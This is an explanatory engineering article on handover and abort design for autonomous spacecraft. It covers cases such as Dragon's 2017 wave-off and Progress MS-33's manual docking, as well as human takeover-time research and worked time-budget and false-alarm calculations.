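# Handover and Abort Design for Autonomous Spacecraft

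## How autonomous spacecraft handle faults and reach their operators

An autonomous spacecraft carries software that can fly part or all of a mission without a person sending each command. Cargo ships reach the International Space Station and probes land on Mars this way. The software follows plans that engineers wrote before the flight, but it sometimes encounters situations the plans don't cover. Handover design deals with how control then passes between the automation and a human. Abort design deals with how the vehicle abandons its planned operation and moves to a safer state. Handovers and aborts both take time, and a moving spacecraft may not have much.

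On 22 February 2017, a SpaceX Dragon cargo ship was approaching the International Space Station from below, and the crew planned to catch it with a robotic arm. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the ship was about seven-tenths of a mile away when its computers found a wrong value in the data on its position relative to the station. The ship could continue, stop, back away or request instructions from the ground. Continuing meant relying on a position estimate that had just failed a check. Stopping beside the station also required knowing where the station was, and waiting for instructions would have used up time while the ship kept moving. According to NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017), the computers triggered an abort. The ship then flew what NASA's *Crew Prepares for U.S. and Russian Space Deliveries* describes as a "racetrack" in front of,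 above and behind the station, to try again the next day.

Software controlled Dragon's 2017 rendezvous with the International Space Station, apart from some manual abort, retreat and hold commands, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX waves off space station cargo delivery for a day* (2017). The spacecraft may have been healthy when it aborted the approach. Engineers first suspected that it had received incorrect values for the station's position and velocity, which disagreed with its GPS data, according to Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday*. The software did not have to find the cause, because backing away was safe whether or not the spacecraft was faulty and delayed the delivery by about a day.

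### Who has the authority to act

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the car industry's levels of automated driving. It defines authority as a system's ability to control its own analysis, organising, deciding and acting.

| Level | What the onboard software does | Who starts an action |
|---|---|---|
| 0, basic controllability | Enters safe mode when a reading goes out of bounds | The ground, for everything else |
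| 1, ground systems assistance | Reports on its own state and surroundings | The ground |
| 2, advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | The ground |
| 3, partial automation | Carries out its own remedies for faults and risks; proposes mission plans | The software for faults; the ground approves mission plans |
| 4, full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | The software, with regular monitoring from the ground |
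| 5, autonomous | Sets its own mission parameters too, and reports on request | The software, with occasional oversight |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for handover. Below Level 3, almost nothing happens while the spacecraft waits for a slow answer from the ground. A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), adds that the spacecraft increasingly controls communication from Level 3 onward. At Level 0, the ground schedules and opens every contact, so a spacecraft in trouble stays in safe mode until the ground contacts it.

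Baker and Phillips concede that their scale gives designers little help and rests on loosely defined terms; they expect it to be used in public relations and talks with lawmakers. Giving each vehicle a single number also hides differences in who controls each decision. The Cygnus cargo ship aborts on its own, which is Level 3 behaviour, but it needs an "authority to proceed" from mission control before each major step of its approach (Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011, *A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS*). *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021), written by four NASA flight directors who worked on Boeing's crew capsule Starliner, describes how the capsule divides authority even during launch. If the rocket fails catastrophically, a detection system on the rocket starts the abort, because a human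 would be too slow. If the cabin leaks, the crew or the ground decides whether to abort, because the designers considered the abort sequence too risky to start automatically in that case. A designer therefore has to assign authority separately for each function and phase of flight.

### What the software does about a failed part

Most spacecraft carry fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) software, which finds a failed part, switches it off and restores the lost function. Dempsey and colleagues give a simple example in which a cooling pump draws too much current. The software detects that the current has crossed a threshold, switches the pump off and starts another.

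A thruster failure is harder to diagnose because it may show only in the vehicle's motion, which can have other causes. This is a practical problem, since several thrusters dropped out during Starliner's crewed approach to the station in June 2024. Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that a 20-newton thruster sits 1.5 metres from the axis about which it turns the vehicle, and that the vehicle's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) is 15,000 kg m².

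1. Detection. The software commands a half-second pulse. The torque is 20 × 1.5 = 30 newton-metres, which gives an angular acceleration of 30 / 15,000 = 0.002 radians per second squared. The pulse should change the rotation rate by 0.001 radians per second, or about 0.06 degrees per second. The gyroscopes register no change. A single miss could be noise, so the software waits for three in a row. With pulses two seconds apart, that takes four seconds from the first miss to the third.
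2. Isolation. The missing rotation has an axis and a direction, and only some thrusters could have produced it. The software narrows the list, checks it against pressure and valve readings, and shuts the valve that feeds the suspect.
3. Recovery. The software gives the work to other thrusters, recalculates how to combine them, and reports the change to the ground.

If the gyroscope is faulty, this procedure shuts down a healthy thruster, so designers put a lot of effort into checking sensors. On Cygnus, each sensor runs internal tests, then the software compares redundant sensors, and finally the navigation filter rejects measurements that stray too far from its prediction. If two sensors disagree, a third is usually enough to identify the faulty one. Sargent and colleagues required these checks to leave enough good measurements for a safe abort at any time, which is a stricter aim than keeping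 the mission going.

Automatic recovery can also do damage. Controllers training for Starliner found that the automation could switch off the last working unit of a redundant set, and that they might have to inhibit steps and do the work by hand.

### Safe mode and its limits

When the software cannot restore a function, an uncrewed spacecraft usually enters safe mode, a minimal state that maintains power, temperature, attitude and radio contact while the craft waits for instructions. It shuts down its instruments and turns its solar panels to the Sun. Controllers then take hours to weeks to return it to normal operation.

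Pausing in safe mode until operators respond suits a probe in cruise, which has nothing nearby to hit, but even there the wait can delay the mission. Spacecraft with electric propulsion thrust almost continuously, and Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) report in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that four days of missed thrust delayed the asteroid probe Dawn's first planned orbit at Ceres by 26 days. They judge that a pause for operators may be acceptable in cruise but could make the mission fail during a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa. Engineers suppressed safe mode altogether for the Cassini probe's entry into orbit at Saturn, because a critical failure then would have lost most of the mission anyway.

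Safe mode is unsafe when a spacecraft is close to a target or the ground. A spacecraft ten metres from a docking port and closing at 0.1 metres per second (illustrative figures) has about 100 seconds until contact. If safe mode turns the solar panels to the Sun, the sensors turn away from the port, and if it shuts down the thrusters, the spacecraft keeps coasting forward. A lander is at greater risk. If it cut its engine while hovering 100 metres above the Moon, it would fall for √(2 × 100 / 1.62) ≈ 11 seconds and hit the surface at about 18 metres per second. These vehicles need a safe action that accounts for their motion.

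### Where the human is, and how long a signal takes

A human aboard faces no radio delay but still needs time to understand the situation before acting well. In 2011, NASA required commercial crew vehicles to have autonomous critical systems and to let the crew override the automation in every phase. Starliner's designers counted the crew as part of the capsule's protection against faults, so they had to replace the crew's role for the uncrewed test flight of 2019. Ground controllers took over the responses for which there was time, and Boeing changed the software to handle the others, for instance by aborting the rendezvous if a single computer failed near the station.

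The human operator can also be aboard the station that the vehicle is approaching. Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS* reports that in March 2026 one of two rendezvous antennas on the Russian cargo ship Progress MS-33 failed to deploy, and the station crew guided the ship in with a manual control system called TORU. The cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov carried out the docking after a flight of almost 50 hours, according to ABC Color's *Acoplan manualmente la Progress MS-33 a la EEI tras daño en antena* (2026). NASA had made the fault public about 40 minutes after liftoff and named him as the backup pilot, according to Live Science's *Russian rocket en route to ISS suffers major antenna glitch*. He had about two days to prepare, which makes this about the easiest kind of handover to design for.

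Most operators work on the ground, and a visit to the space station involves more than one control centre. In 1994 the station programme decided to let visiting vehicles fly from their own control centres, so Dragon's controllers work in California and Cygnus's in Virginia, while Houston runs the station. *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015) explains that planners drew zones around the station partly to define where joint operations begin and who is in charge from that point.

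Distance divided by the speed of light gives the least possible delay:

| Location of the spacecraft | Signal path, one way | Delay, one way | Delay, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, through a relay satellite | About 71,000 km or more | About 0.25 seconds | About 0.5 seconds |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 401 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |

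Processing and waiting for a link add to these figures. Starliner depended mainly on NASA's relay satellites. Controllers normally book time on them weeks ahead, so after a late change of plan there may be no slot free at a moment as critical as docking. Gaps in contact grow longer farther from Earth. Amini and colleagues cite a proposed Mercury lander that would work through the night there without contact for six weeks. Their criterion for autonomy compares the time the ground needs to receive data, analyse it, plan and send a command with how quickly events unfold at the spacecraft. If the ground would take too long to respond and nobody could have predicted the events, the decision has to be made on board.

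### Alert, handover, hold and abort

An alert draws a person's attention to a problem without changing control or trajectory. An operator who mistakes an alert for a handover may believe the automation has given up control when it is still flying the spacecraft. A handover changes who is in control but need not change the trajectory. Progress MS-33 still went to its port after a handover. A hold pauses the operation and keeps the spacecraft in position while someone decides what to do. An abort ends the planned operation, and the spacecraft's physical response depends on the phase. Dragon flew around the station, whereas a Starliner abort during launch separates the capsule from its rocket and brings it down in the water.

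Cygnus must use propellant to stay at a hold point 250 metres below the station, because orbital motion tends to pull it away. The standard equations for two craft in neighbouring orbits give the acceleration needed to stay there as 3n²x, where n is the station's orbital rate (about 0.00113 radians per second) and x is the distance below the station. This is roughly 0.00096 metres per second squared, so each hour spent waiting for a decision uses propellant worth about 3.4 metres per second of velocity change.

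An approaching spacecraft usually holds at the edge of a keep-out zone, the volume around a target that it may enter only with permission and along a set corridor. The on-orbit servicing standard of JAXA, the Japanese space agency, defines the zone as a region that the approaching craft must not enter unintentionally, sized to allow for errors in estimates of orbit and attitude. The International Space Station's inner zone is called the Keep Out Sphere. On the 2019 test flight, Starliner's software was to hold the spacecraft outside the sphere until controllers were satisfied with its behaviour and sent a command to advance.

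A flight rule is a decision written before flight for a stated condition. For the same approach, the station crew had instructions to command an abort if Starliner broke predefined limits, so nobody would have had to debate the decision as the capsule closed in.

Fault tolerance is the number of further failures a system can suffer without losing a critical function. Cygnus has three independent strings of thrusters. If any one string can fly the abort, the ship can lose two at the start, and only one more after the first failure. NASA's rule for catastrophic hazards, as Dempsey and colleagues quote it, requires that no combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each can disable or kill a person or destroy the spacecraft.

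### How a human command can add risk

An operator's command can come too late to fully correct a fault. On Starliner's test flight in December 2019, the mission clock was wrong by about 11 hours, so the software treated the burn that should have put the capsule into a stable orbit as already past. Controllers sent a replacement burn, but interference kept breaking the link, and they could not synchronise the thrusting and pointing sequences before ignition. The capsule began firing its thrusters while still pointing its solar arrays at the Sun. This used propellant it needed for docking, so it could not visit the station, though the controllers' intervention did put it into a stable orbit.

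A command can also arrive on time but be based on a misunderstanding or bad data. In a simulation of Starliner's return, controllers inhibited one step of the automatic sequence because a failure would have kept it from working properly. They had not realised that this step also held back the ones after it. The later commands ran at once, and the team had to undo capsule settings meant for re-entry. The designers of Cygnus planned for a faulty position update from the ground by giving operators a reset to overwrite it.

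Finally, the command may order the wrong manoeuvre for that moment, even if it would have been right an hour earlier. For example, the effect of ordering Cygnus to stop all thrust depends on how far its approach has progressed. Before the final approach begins, its planned manoeuvres must leave it on a path that would stay outside the station's larger approach zone for at least 24 hours without further thrust. From then until it has permission to enter the Keep Out Sphere, its drift path must stay outside the sphere for at least four orbits, or about six hours. Once it is inside, the requirements that Sargent and colleagues list keep it within an approach corridor but do not guarantee a safe drift path. An operator who shuts off the thrusters 1.4 kilometres below the station therefore has hours to decide what to do next, but shutting them off inside the sphere may set the ship drifting toward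 the station.

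## How long people need to take over, and in which flight phases they can help

Designers need to know how long people take to resume control from automation before deciding which situations to leave to them, because an operator may have six hours to act or only 20 seconds. Most measurements come from studies of car drivers. Researchers have put thousands of drivers in simulators, let software do the driving, and timed the drivers' responses to an alarm or a hazard. Astronauts and flight controllers have far more training than these drivers, but their alarms are rarer and the faults they face are less familiar, so designers have to adjust the driving figures before applying them to a spacecraft.

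### Why it is hard to take over after watching

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People are bad at watching a display that hardly changes. Their manual skills fade without practice, and someone who hasn't been controlling a process knows little about its current state. They then have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the work is hardest. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators so little practice.

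Human-factors researchers describe a person in this state as out of the loop. The person has lost situation awareness. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the task, and predicting what will happen next. Suppose an astronaut is watching a cargo ship approach the station. She has to read the ship's distance and speed, recognise that it is moving too fast for that distance, and work out when it will arrive. If an alarm makes her look up from other work, she can read the numbers almost at once, but comparing them with what the ship should be doing takes longer because she has to reconstruct the last few minutes of the approach.

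Experiments in fields such as aviation and process control support much of Bainbridge's argument. On average, people with more automation did better while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. They also knew less about the state of the system. These losses were most likely when the automation chose or recommended actions rather than only analysing information. Spacecraft software already does this at Level 2 of Baker and Phillips's scale, so even an operator who approves every action may be losing track of the spacecraft.

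The pooled evidence for this pattern comes from only 18 studies, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and think simple tasks do not reproduce their behaviour. Research on partially automated cars is also divided, with some studies finding an unsuitable mental workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*). Some of the studies also recorded many more glances away from the road.

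For space operations, Smith and colleagues cite research in which deliberately lowering a system's autonomy improved people's situation awareness, and similar research on systems with signal delays. A designer could apply this by having the crew make some routine decisions during an approach so that they stay aware of what the spacecraft is doing. The crew would then have less attention for other work, and the designer would have to accept that they will make some mistakes in those decisions.

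### How quickly drivers take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automated driving system or read a newspaper until it asked them to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for working from the mean or median, because that leaves out the slower drivers.

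*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

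The same meta-analysis compared pairs of conditions within experiments, which gives a better idea of what caused the differences:

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the takeover (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
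| Takeover request that drivers could anticipate (few studies) | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

These figures are harder to apply because takeover time depends partly on how much time people have. People with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can reflect choice as well as ability. Takeovers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The driver who took 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's relaxed experiment might have been much faster in an emergency.

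Other features of the experiments make people look faster than they would be in practice. The reported averages usually left out drivers who never responded. Participants knew they were in an experiment about automated driving, and most experiments tested each person more than once. Zhang and colleagues warn that extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause accidents, and that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget.

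Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, so an average can hide very slow responses. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed response times, the spread on the logarithmic scale would be √ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) ≈ 0.41. One takeover in 100 would then last longer than about 10.3 seconds, more than twice the average.

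### The first action and a good decision

Most driving studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This measure doesn't distinguish a driver who steers around the hazard from one who swerves into the next lane without looking. Several experiments in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard.

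In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) suggest giving the driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The buffer allows for prediction errors and reduces the pressure on the driver. They compared the times researchers had recommended with the takeover times in the same experiments, and found an average of 2.65 seconds for takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. The driver therefore needs more than twice as long after the first input as before it. The recommended totals ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because some researchers judged takeovers by collisions and others by comfort.

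A spacecraft operator may also have to choose between actions with very different consequences. *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment* (Alemany, Morse and Easter, 2007) breaks such a decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. The confirming step, which has no equivalent in the driving experiments, is included because human spaceflight usually requires someone to check a critical decision.

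They then modelled how the chance of a correct decision depends on the time available. For every combination of people and computers they tried, the chance rose with time but levelled off below 100%. They expected computers to do best at routine navigation, and people with computer support to do best at planning a new way home after a failure. Their inputs were their own estimates, in arbitrary units of time, so the model cannot show how many seconds a controller needs. It does show why the best decision-maker can depend on the deadline. If only a few seconds are available, a quick computer is more useful than a team that would eventually find the best answer.

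An abort button shortens the time the crew needs to decide, because they can send a ship away without first finding the fault, as Dragon's software did in 2017. If the abort might be unsafe in the current flight phase, the operator has to work out what it would do, and so needs longer to decide.

### Applying the results to crews and controllers

Training should make spacecraft operators faster than ordinary drivers. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from four car manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, less than half the average in the mostly simulator-based meta-analysis. The review attributes the gap to differences between real cars and simulators, but the drivers may also explain part of it, because companies testing automated cars need trained and alert safety drivers. Astronauts and controllers should respond quickly to the particular faults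 they rehearse, but they first have to work out what is happening when a fault is one nobody has rehearsed.

Spacecraft faults are also much rarer than the alarms in an experiment. In the Southampton simulator, takeover requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. *NASA’S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* reports that the International Space Station has averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control. That is about one every seven months, and a controller who works only some of the shifts may wait much longer. Drivers became a second faster by their second takeover, so results from people who had just practised probably overestimate how quickly a controller would respond to the first real emergency in months.

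Control centres make up for some of this by having many people watch the data. More than 80 people monitor the station's data each day, with over 600 years of combined experience on its systems. A person watching one system is more likely to notice a small change in it than a driver reading a newspaper is to notice a change in the traffic. But a team also has to share information and agree on what to do. In the lunar outpost model, teamwork lets people process data faster but delays each decision.

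The crew may know less than the ground. Station crew members usually cannot see the telemetry that controllers use, because nobody expects them to monitor it. During complicated procedures, the crew often stops and waits while engineers on the ground consult their data. Buckland and colleagues found that on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control to deal with significant anomalies in real time. An astronaut near the spacecraft can therefore act sooner than the ground can, but may need the ground's help to choose the right action.

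The largest difference is how fast the vehicles move. A car at 70 mph covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, while a cargo ship approaching a station at 0.07 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. A response that would be far too slow on a motorway may be quick enough for a docking if the ship keeps to its planned speed.

### The time budget formula

A designer can compare the time a human response needs with the time left before the point of no return, the last moment at which a safe action still works:

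Time needed = detect + notify + understand + decide + transmit + execute

Margin = time to the point of no return − time needed

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until the software or a person recognises that something is wrong. Notification is the time the alert takes to reach the operator, including any signal delay. The operator then needs time to understand the situation and decide what to do. Transmission is the time the command takes to reach the spacecraft, and execution lasts until the engines or thrusters begin the safe action. If these steps together take longer than the time available, the operator cannot help.

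The driving figures cover only the time people take to understand, decide, and then move a hand or foot. A designer who treats 2.7 seconds as the whole response time leaves out the other four terms.

The three cases below use 2.7 seconds, rounded from the average in the meta-analysis; 25.7 seconds, the slow end of Eriksson and Stanton's range; and an illustrative 60 seconds for a considered decision by one person, checked by another. The other inputs are also illustrative, except for the signal delays and the distances and speeds in the docking case.

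### A docking with the crew watching

Suppose a vehicle is 20 metres from a station and closing at 0.07 metres per second, so it will make contact in 20 / 0.07 ≈ 286 seconds. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.02 metres per second squared. Stopping from this speed takes 0.07² / (2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.12 metres, which puts the point of no return 284 seconds away. The software needs 5 seconds to detect a fault and 1 second to alert the crew, the crew's command takes 1 second to reach the vehicle, and the thrusters begin to act 3 seconds later. Adding the slow takeover time of 25.7 seconds to these 10 seconds gives a total response time of 35.7 seconds. This leaves a margin of 248 seconds, enough for the crew to spend several minutes discussing a strange sensor reading.

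This generous margin assumes that the vehicle keeps its speed. Suppose instead that a thruster sticks open and pushes it toward the station at 0.01 metres per second squared, as a 100-newton thruster would do to a 10-tonne vehicle. After t seconds the speed is 0.07 + 0.01t, and the distance left is 20 − 0.07t − 0.005t². The crew must shut the thruster's valve and start braking while the vehicle can still stop within that distance:

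(0.07 + 0.01t)² / (2 × 0.02) = 20 − 0.07t − 0.005t²

This gives t ≈ 45 seconds. By then the vehicle is moving at about 0.52 metres per second and has 6.7 metres left. An average takeover leaves 32 seconds to spare, a slow one leaves 9 seconds, and a considered decision comes 25 seconds too late. The crew have time to use an abort they have prepared for, but not to diagnose the thruster first.

Approaching more slowly would give the crew little extra time. Halving the speed to 0.035 metres per second doubles the time to contact in a steady approach, but with a stuck thruster it delays the point of no return by only about 3 seconds, because the thruster soon supplies most of the speed. If the fault begins 40 metres away instead of 20, the crew gains about 21 seconds. Designers should therefore base the time budget on the worst fault they expect people to handle, rather than on the planned approach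 speed.

### The last 20 seconds of a lunar landing

Suppose a lander develops a problem 20 seconds before touchdown while controllers on Earth are watching. The lander needs time to stop its descent and climb away, so assume an abort must begin at least 5 seconds before touchdown. That leaves 15 seconds. Detecting the problem takes 1 second, the data and the command each take 1.3 seconds to travel, and the lander takes 1 second to act on the command. These delays total 4.6 seconds, which leaves the controllers 10.4 seconds to understand the problem and decide whether to abort.

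With the average takeover time, supervision from Earth looks practical because the command would arrive with almost 8 seconds to spare. With the slow time of 25.7 seconds, the command would take effect 30 seconds after the fault began, about 10 seconds after the lander had reached the ground. The slow time is pessimistic for controllers, who would be far more alert during a landing than a driver with a newspaper. Even so, one in 100 of the older drivers in the earlier calculation would use almost all of the 10.4 seconds before making a first input, leaving no time to confirm the decision.

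The controllers on Earth would also make that decision with slightly old data, and they are too likely to respond late for the landing to depend on them. A crew on board would avoid the signal delay and could feel the lander move, which is one reason engineers still disagree about manual control of lunar landers.

### A seven-minute landing on Mars

A spacecraft takes about seven minutes (420 seconds) to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. When Mars is at its closest, a signal takes about 183 seconds each way, or 367 seconds for the round trip. Allowing 1 second each for detection and execution brings the total to 369 seconds, which in theory leaves people on Earth 51 seconds to help.

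They could use that time only for a fault at the very start of the entry. With the average takeover time, their command would arrive before touchdown if the fault occurred in the first 48 seconds. With the slow time, the fault would have to occur in the first 25 seconds, and with a 60-second decision, no command would arrive in time. These limits are far too generous because they assume the command can arrive as late as touchdown, when the parachute and engines have to work well before then. The command also could not stop the landing, since a capsule that has entered the atmosphere cannot return to space.

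Once the one-way delay exceeds 210 seconds, a signal's round trip takes longer than the seven-minute landing. The delay reaches 210 seconds when Mars is about 63 million kilometres from Earth, not far beyond its closest approach. With a delay of ten minutes, the spacecraft would have been on the ground for three minutes when Earth received the first signal from its entry. Better training or displays would not let operators respond in time.

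The table gives the margin in seconds for each case:

| Case | Time available | Time needed apart from the human | Margin with 2.7 s | Margin with 25.7 s | Margin with 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, steady approach | 284 | 10 | 271 | 248 | 214 |
| Docking, thruster stuck open | 45 | 10 | 32 | 9 | −25 |
| Lunar landing, last 20 seconds | 15 | 4.6 | 8 | −15 | −50 |
| Mars landing, shortest delay | 420 | 369 | 48 | 25 | −9 |
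| Mars landing, ten-minute delay | 420 | 1,202 | −785 | −808 | −842 |

The choice of takeover time changes whether a person can help with the lunar landing and, if the decision needs checking, with the stuck thruster. It hardly matters for the steady docking or the distant Mars landing, where other terms matter more. Designers should therefore focus on measuring human response times in the borderline cases. They could test their own operators in realistic simulations and use a slow percentile of the results, since the figures from driving are only a stand-in.

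### Who should decide in each phase

Smith and colleagues distinguish human-in-the-loop robots, which need a human command before each action, from human-on-the-loop robots, which act while a human supervises and can veto. The five space robotics professionals they interviewed expected people to keep setting high-level goals and automation to handle work under extreme time pressure. One described a mission in which the spacecraft had to do everything itself because the signal lag was at least an hour and operations lasted only a few minutes.

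The time budget suggests the following division for typical missions. A particular vehicle may need a different one.

| Phase or event | Time for a response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, with the spacecraft stable | Hours to weeks | Human decides; the spacecraft can wait in safe mode |
| Entry into orbit or a close flyby of a distant planet | Often less than the signal delay | Automation acts alone and reports |
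| Catastrophic rocket failure during launch | Too short for a human | Automation acts alone and reports |
| Cabin leak during launch | Depends on the size of the leak | Human decides, if the automatic abort is riskier than a short delay |
| Waiting at a hold point near a station | Hours, at a cost in propellant | Human decides whether to continue |
| Steady final approach to a station | Minutes | Automation flies; human may veto |
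| Sudden thruster fault close to a station | Less than a minute | Automation acts alone; the crew can order a prepared abort as a backup |
| Early part of a lunar descent | Minutes | Automation flies; human may veto |
| Last 20 seconds of a lunar landing, supervised from Earth | About 10 seconds to understand and decide | Automation acts alone and reports |
| Mars entry and landing | Usually none | Automation acts alone and reports |
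| On the surface, with the spacecraft stable | Hours or more | Human decides what to do next |

The software needs authority to act on fast faults, such as a stuck thruster, even while the crew supervises the approach. If it had to wait for approval, every abort would have to allow time for the crew's slowest response.

A veto is also useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, and the spacecraft needs a default action in case the operator doesn't answer. The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, which Eriksson quotes in slides for the European L3Pilot project, sets a similar default for cars. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must start a manoeuvre to minimise risk, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. Some drivers in Eriksson's experiment with Stanton took more than 20 seconds to take over.

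Designers sometimes give people a larger role than the time budget justifies. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues described adding human involvement that a system did not need, so that astronauts would have something to do on a long mission. That is reasonable if the crew can be late or wrong without endangering the mission. In a phase with a negative margin, the vehicle has to stay safe without their help.

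## When and how the spacecraft should call an operator

Operators can use the time in a time budget only if an alert reaches them early enough to make a decision and they believe the alert. Designers therefore have to decide what triggers a call, how strong the evidence must be, what the message should contain, and how it will reach someone who can act.

### What sets off a call

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit on one measurement, such as a maximum battery temperature. Engineers can test it easily, and it catches any fault that pushes the measurement past the limit. It misses a reading that is within the limit but wrong for what the spacecraft is doing.

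*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, reports that engineers had to revise the alarm limits repeatedly on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998 to test new technology. They first set each limit just outside the range of values seen since launch. Several alarms soon went off, and the engineers found that they had written many limits in physical units while the software stored raw sensor numbers. Later alarms came from real but harmless changes. Some temperatures fell as the probe moved away from the Sun, and power and temperature readings left their usual ranges when the probe turned to take navigation pictures.

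Wider limits would have stopped these alarms but could have hidden real faults. The software could apply different limits to different activities, so the team instead extended its definition of a manoeuvre to cover the whole turn. Somebody still has to work out the limits for each activity, and when DeCoste and colleagues asked for them, they generally received a single set to use for everything.

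The probe also carried software that learned its alarm limits from normal data. In ground tests, it flagged a heater that switched on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had programmed it to do so. On board, it monitored only 10 temperature sensors and raised three alarms during the main mission. Two came from harmless turns, and the engineers had not explained the third when they wrote their report.

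A trigger for unfamiliar inputs can catch a fault that nobody listed in advance, but it measures how unusual an input is rather than how dangerous. With this trigger, software that recognises craters in landing pictures might raise an alarm over harmless long shadows, yet accept a clear picture in which it has matched the wrong crater. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues point out in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that testing cannot cover every case, because adaptable software may behave differently in flight.

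Comparing sensors can expose a wrong reading that looks plausible on its own, as it did during Dragon's 2017 approach. The comparison fails if both sensors have the same error, for example because they rely on the same faulty clock.

A forecast can warn operators earlier than a fixed limit. Suppose a battery is 60% full, loses 5 percentage points an hour and must stay above 20%. An alarm set at 20% would go off after eight hours, but a forecast could alert operators immediately. If the loss might be anywhere from 4 to 8 points an hour, the battery has between 5 and 10 hours left, and operators should plan for 5. Forecasts miss sudden failures, such as a burst pipe, because there is no earlier trend to extend.

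The last trigger is a planner's failure to find a workable schedule. A planner is software that turns goals into a schedule that fits the available power, time and data storage. Most spacecraft instead follow commands with fixed times. Freed and colleagues explain that if conditions differ from what those commands assumed, the spacecraft abandons the sequence and waits for Earth. A planner can often find another schedule without help.

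This reduces the number of calls, but Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that a planner may hide a weak subsystem by rescheduling tasks around it. As a battery weakened, for example, the planner might drop one minor observation a day, then three, and still produce a valid plan every time. To catch this, a designer could have the spacecraft also call an operator when the planner starts dropping goals it used to achieve.

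### How strong the evidence should be

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if emergencies are rare. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the software makes 100,000 checks and one in 1,000 takes place during a real emergency. It detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Of the 100 checks made during an emergency, it catches 99. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. The chance that a call is real is therefore:

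99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Emergencies may be much rarer than this. If the same detector checked the International Space Station once an hour, it would make about 88 false calls a year. The station averages 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, so fewer than 2% of the detector's calls would be real.

Designers can improve these figures by adding a second check that uses different evidence. The table assumes that it is as accurate as the first:

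| When the software calls | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Both of two independent checks raise an alarm | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Either of two independent checks raises an alarm | Almost 100 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both checks raise an alarm, but 10% of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second | 98 | 109 | 47% |

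Requiring both checks to agree removes 99% of the false calls but makes the spacecraft miss about one more emergency in every 100. The improvement depends heavily on the checks being independent. If they share a sensor or a position estimate, one error can trigger both or prevent both from triggering.

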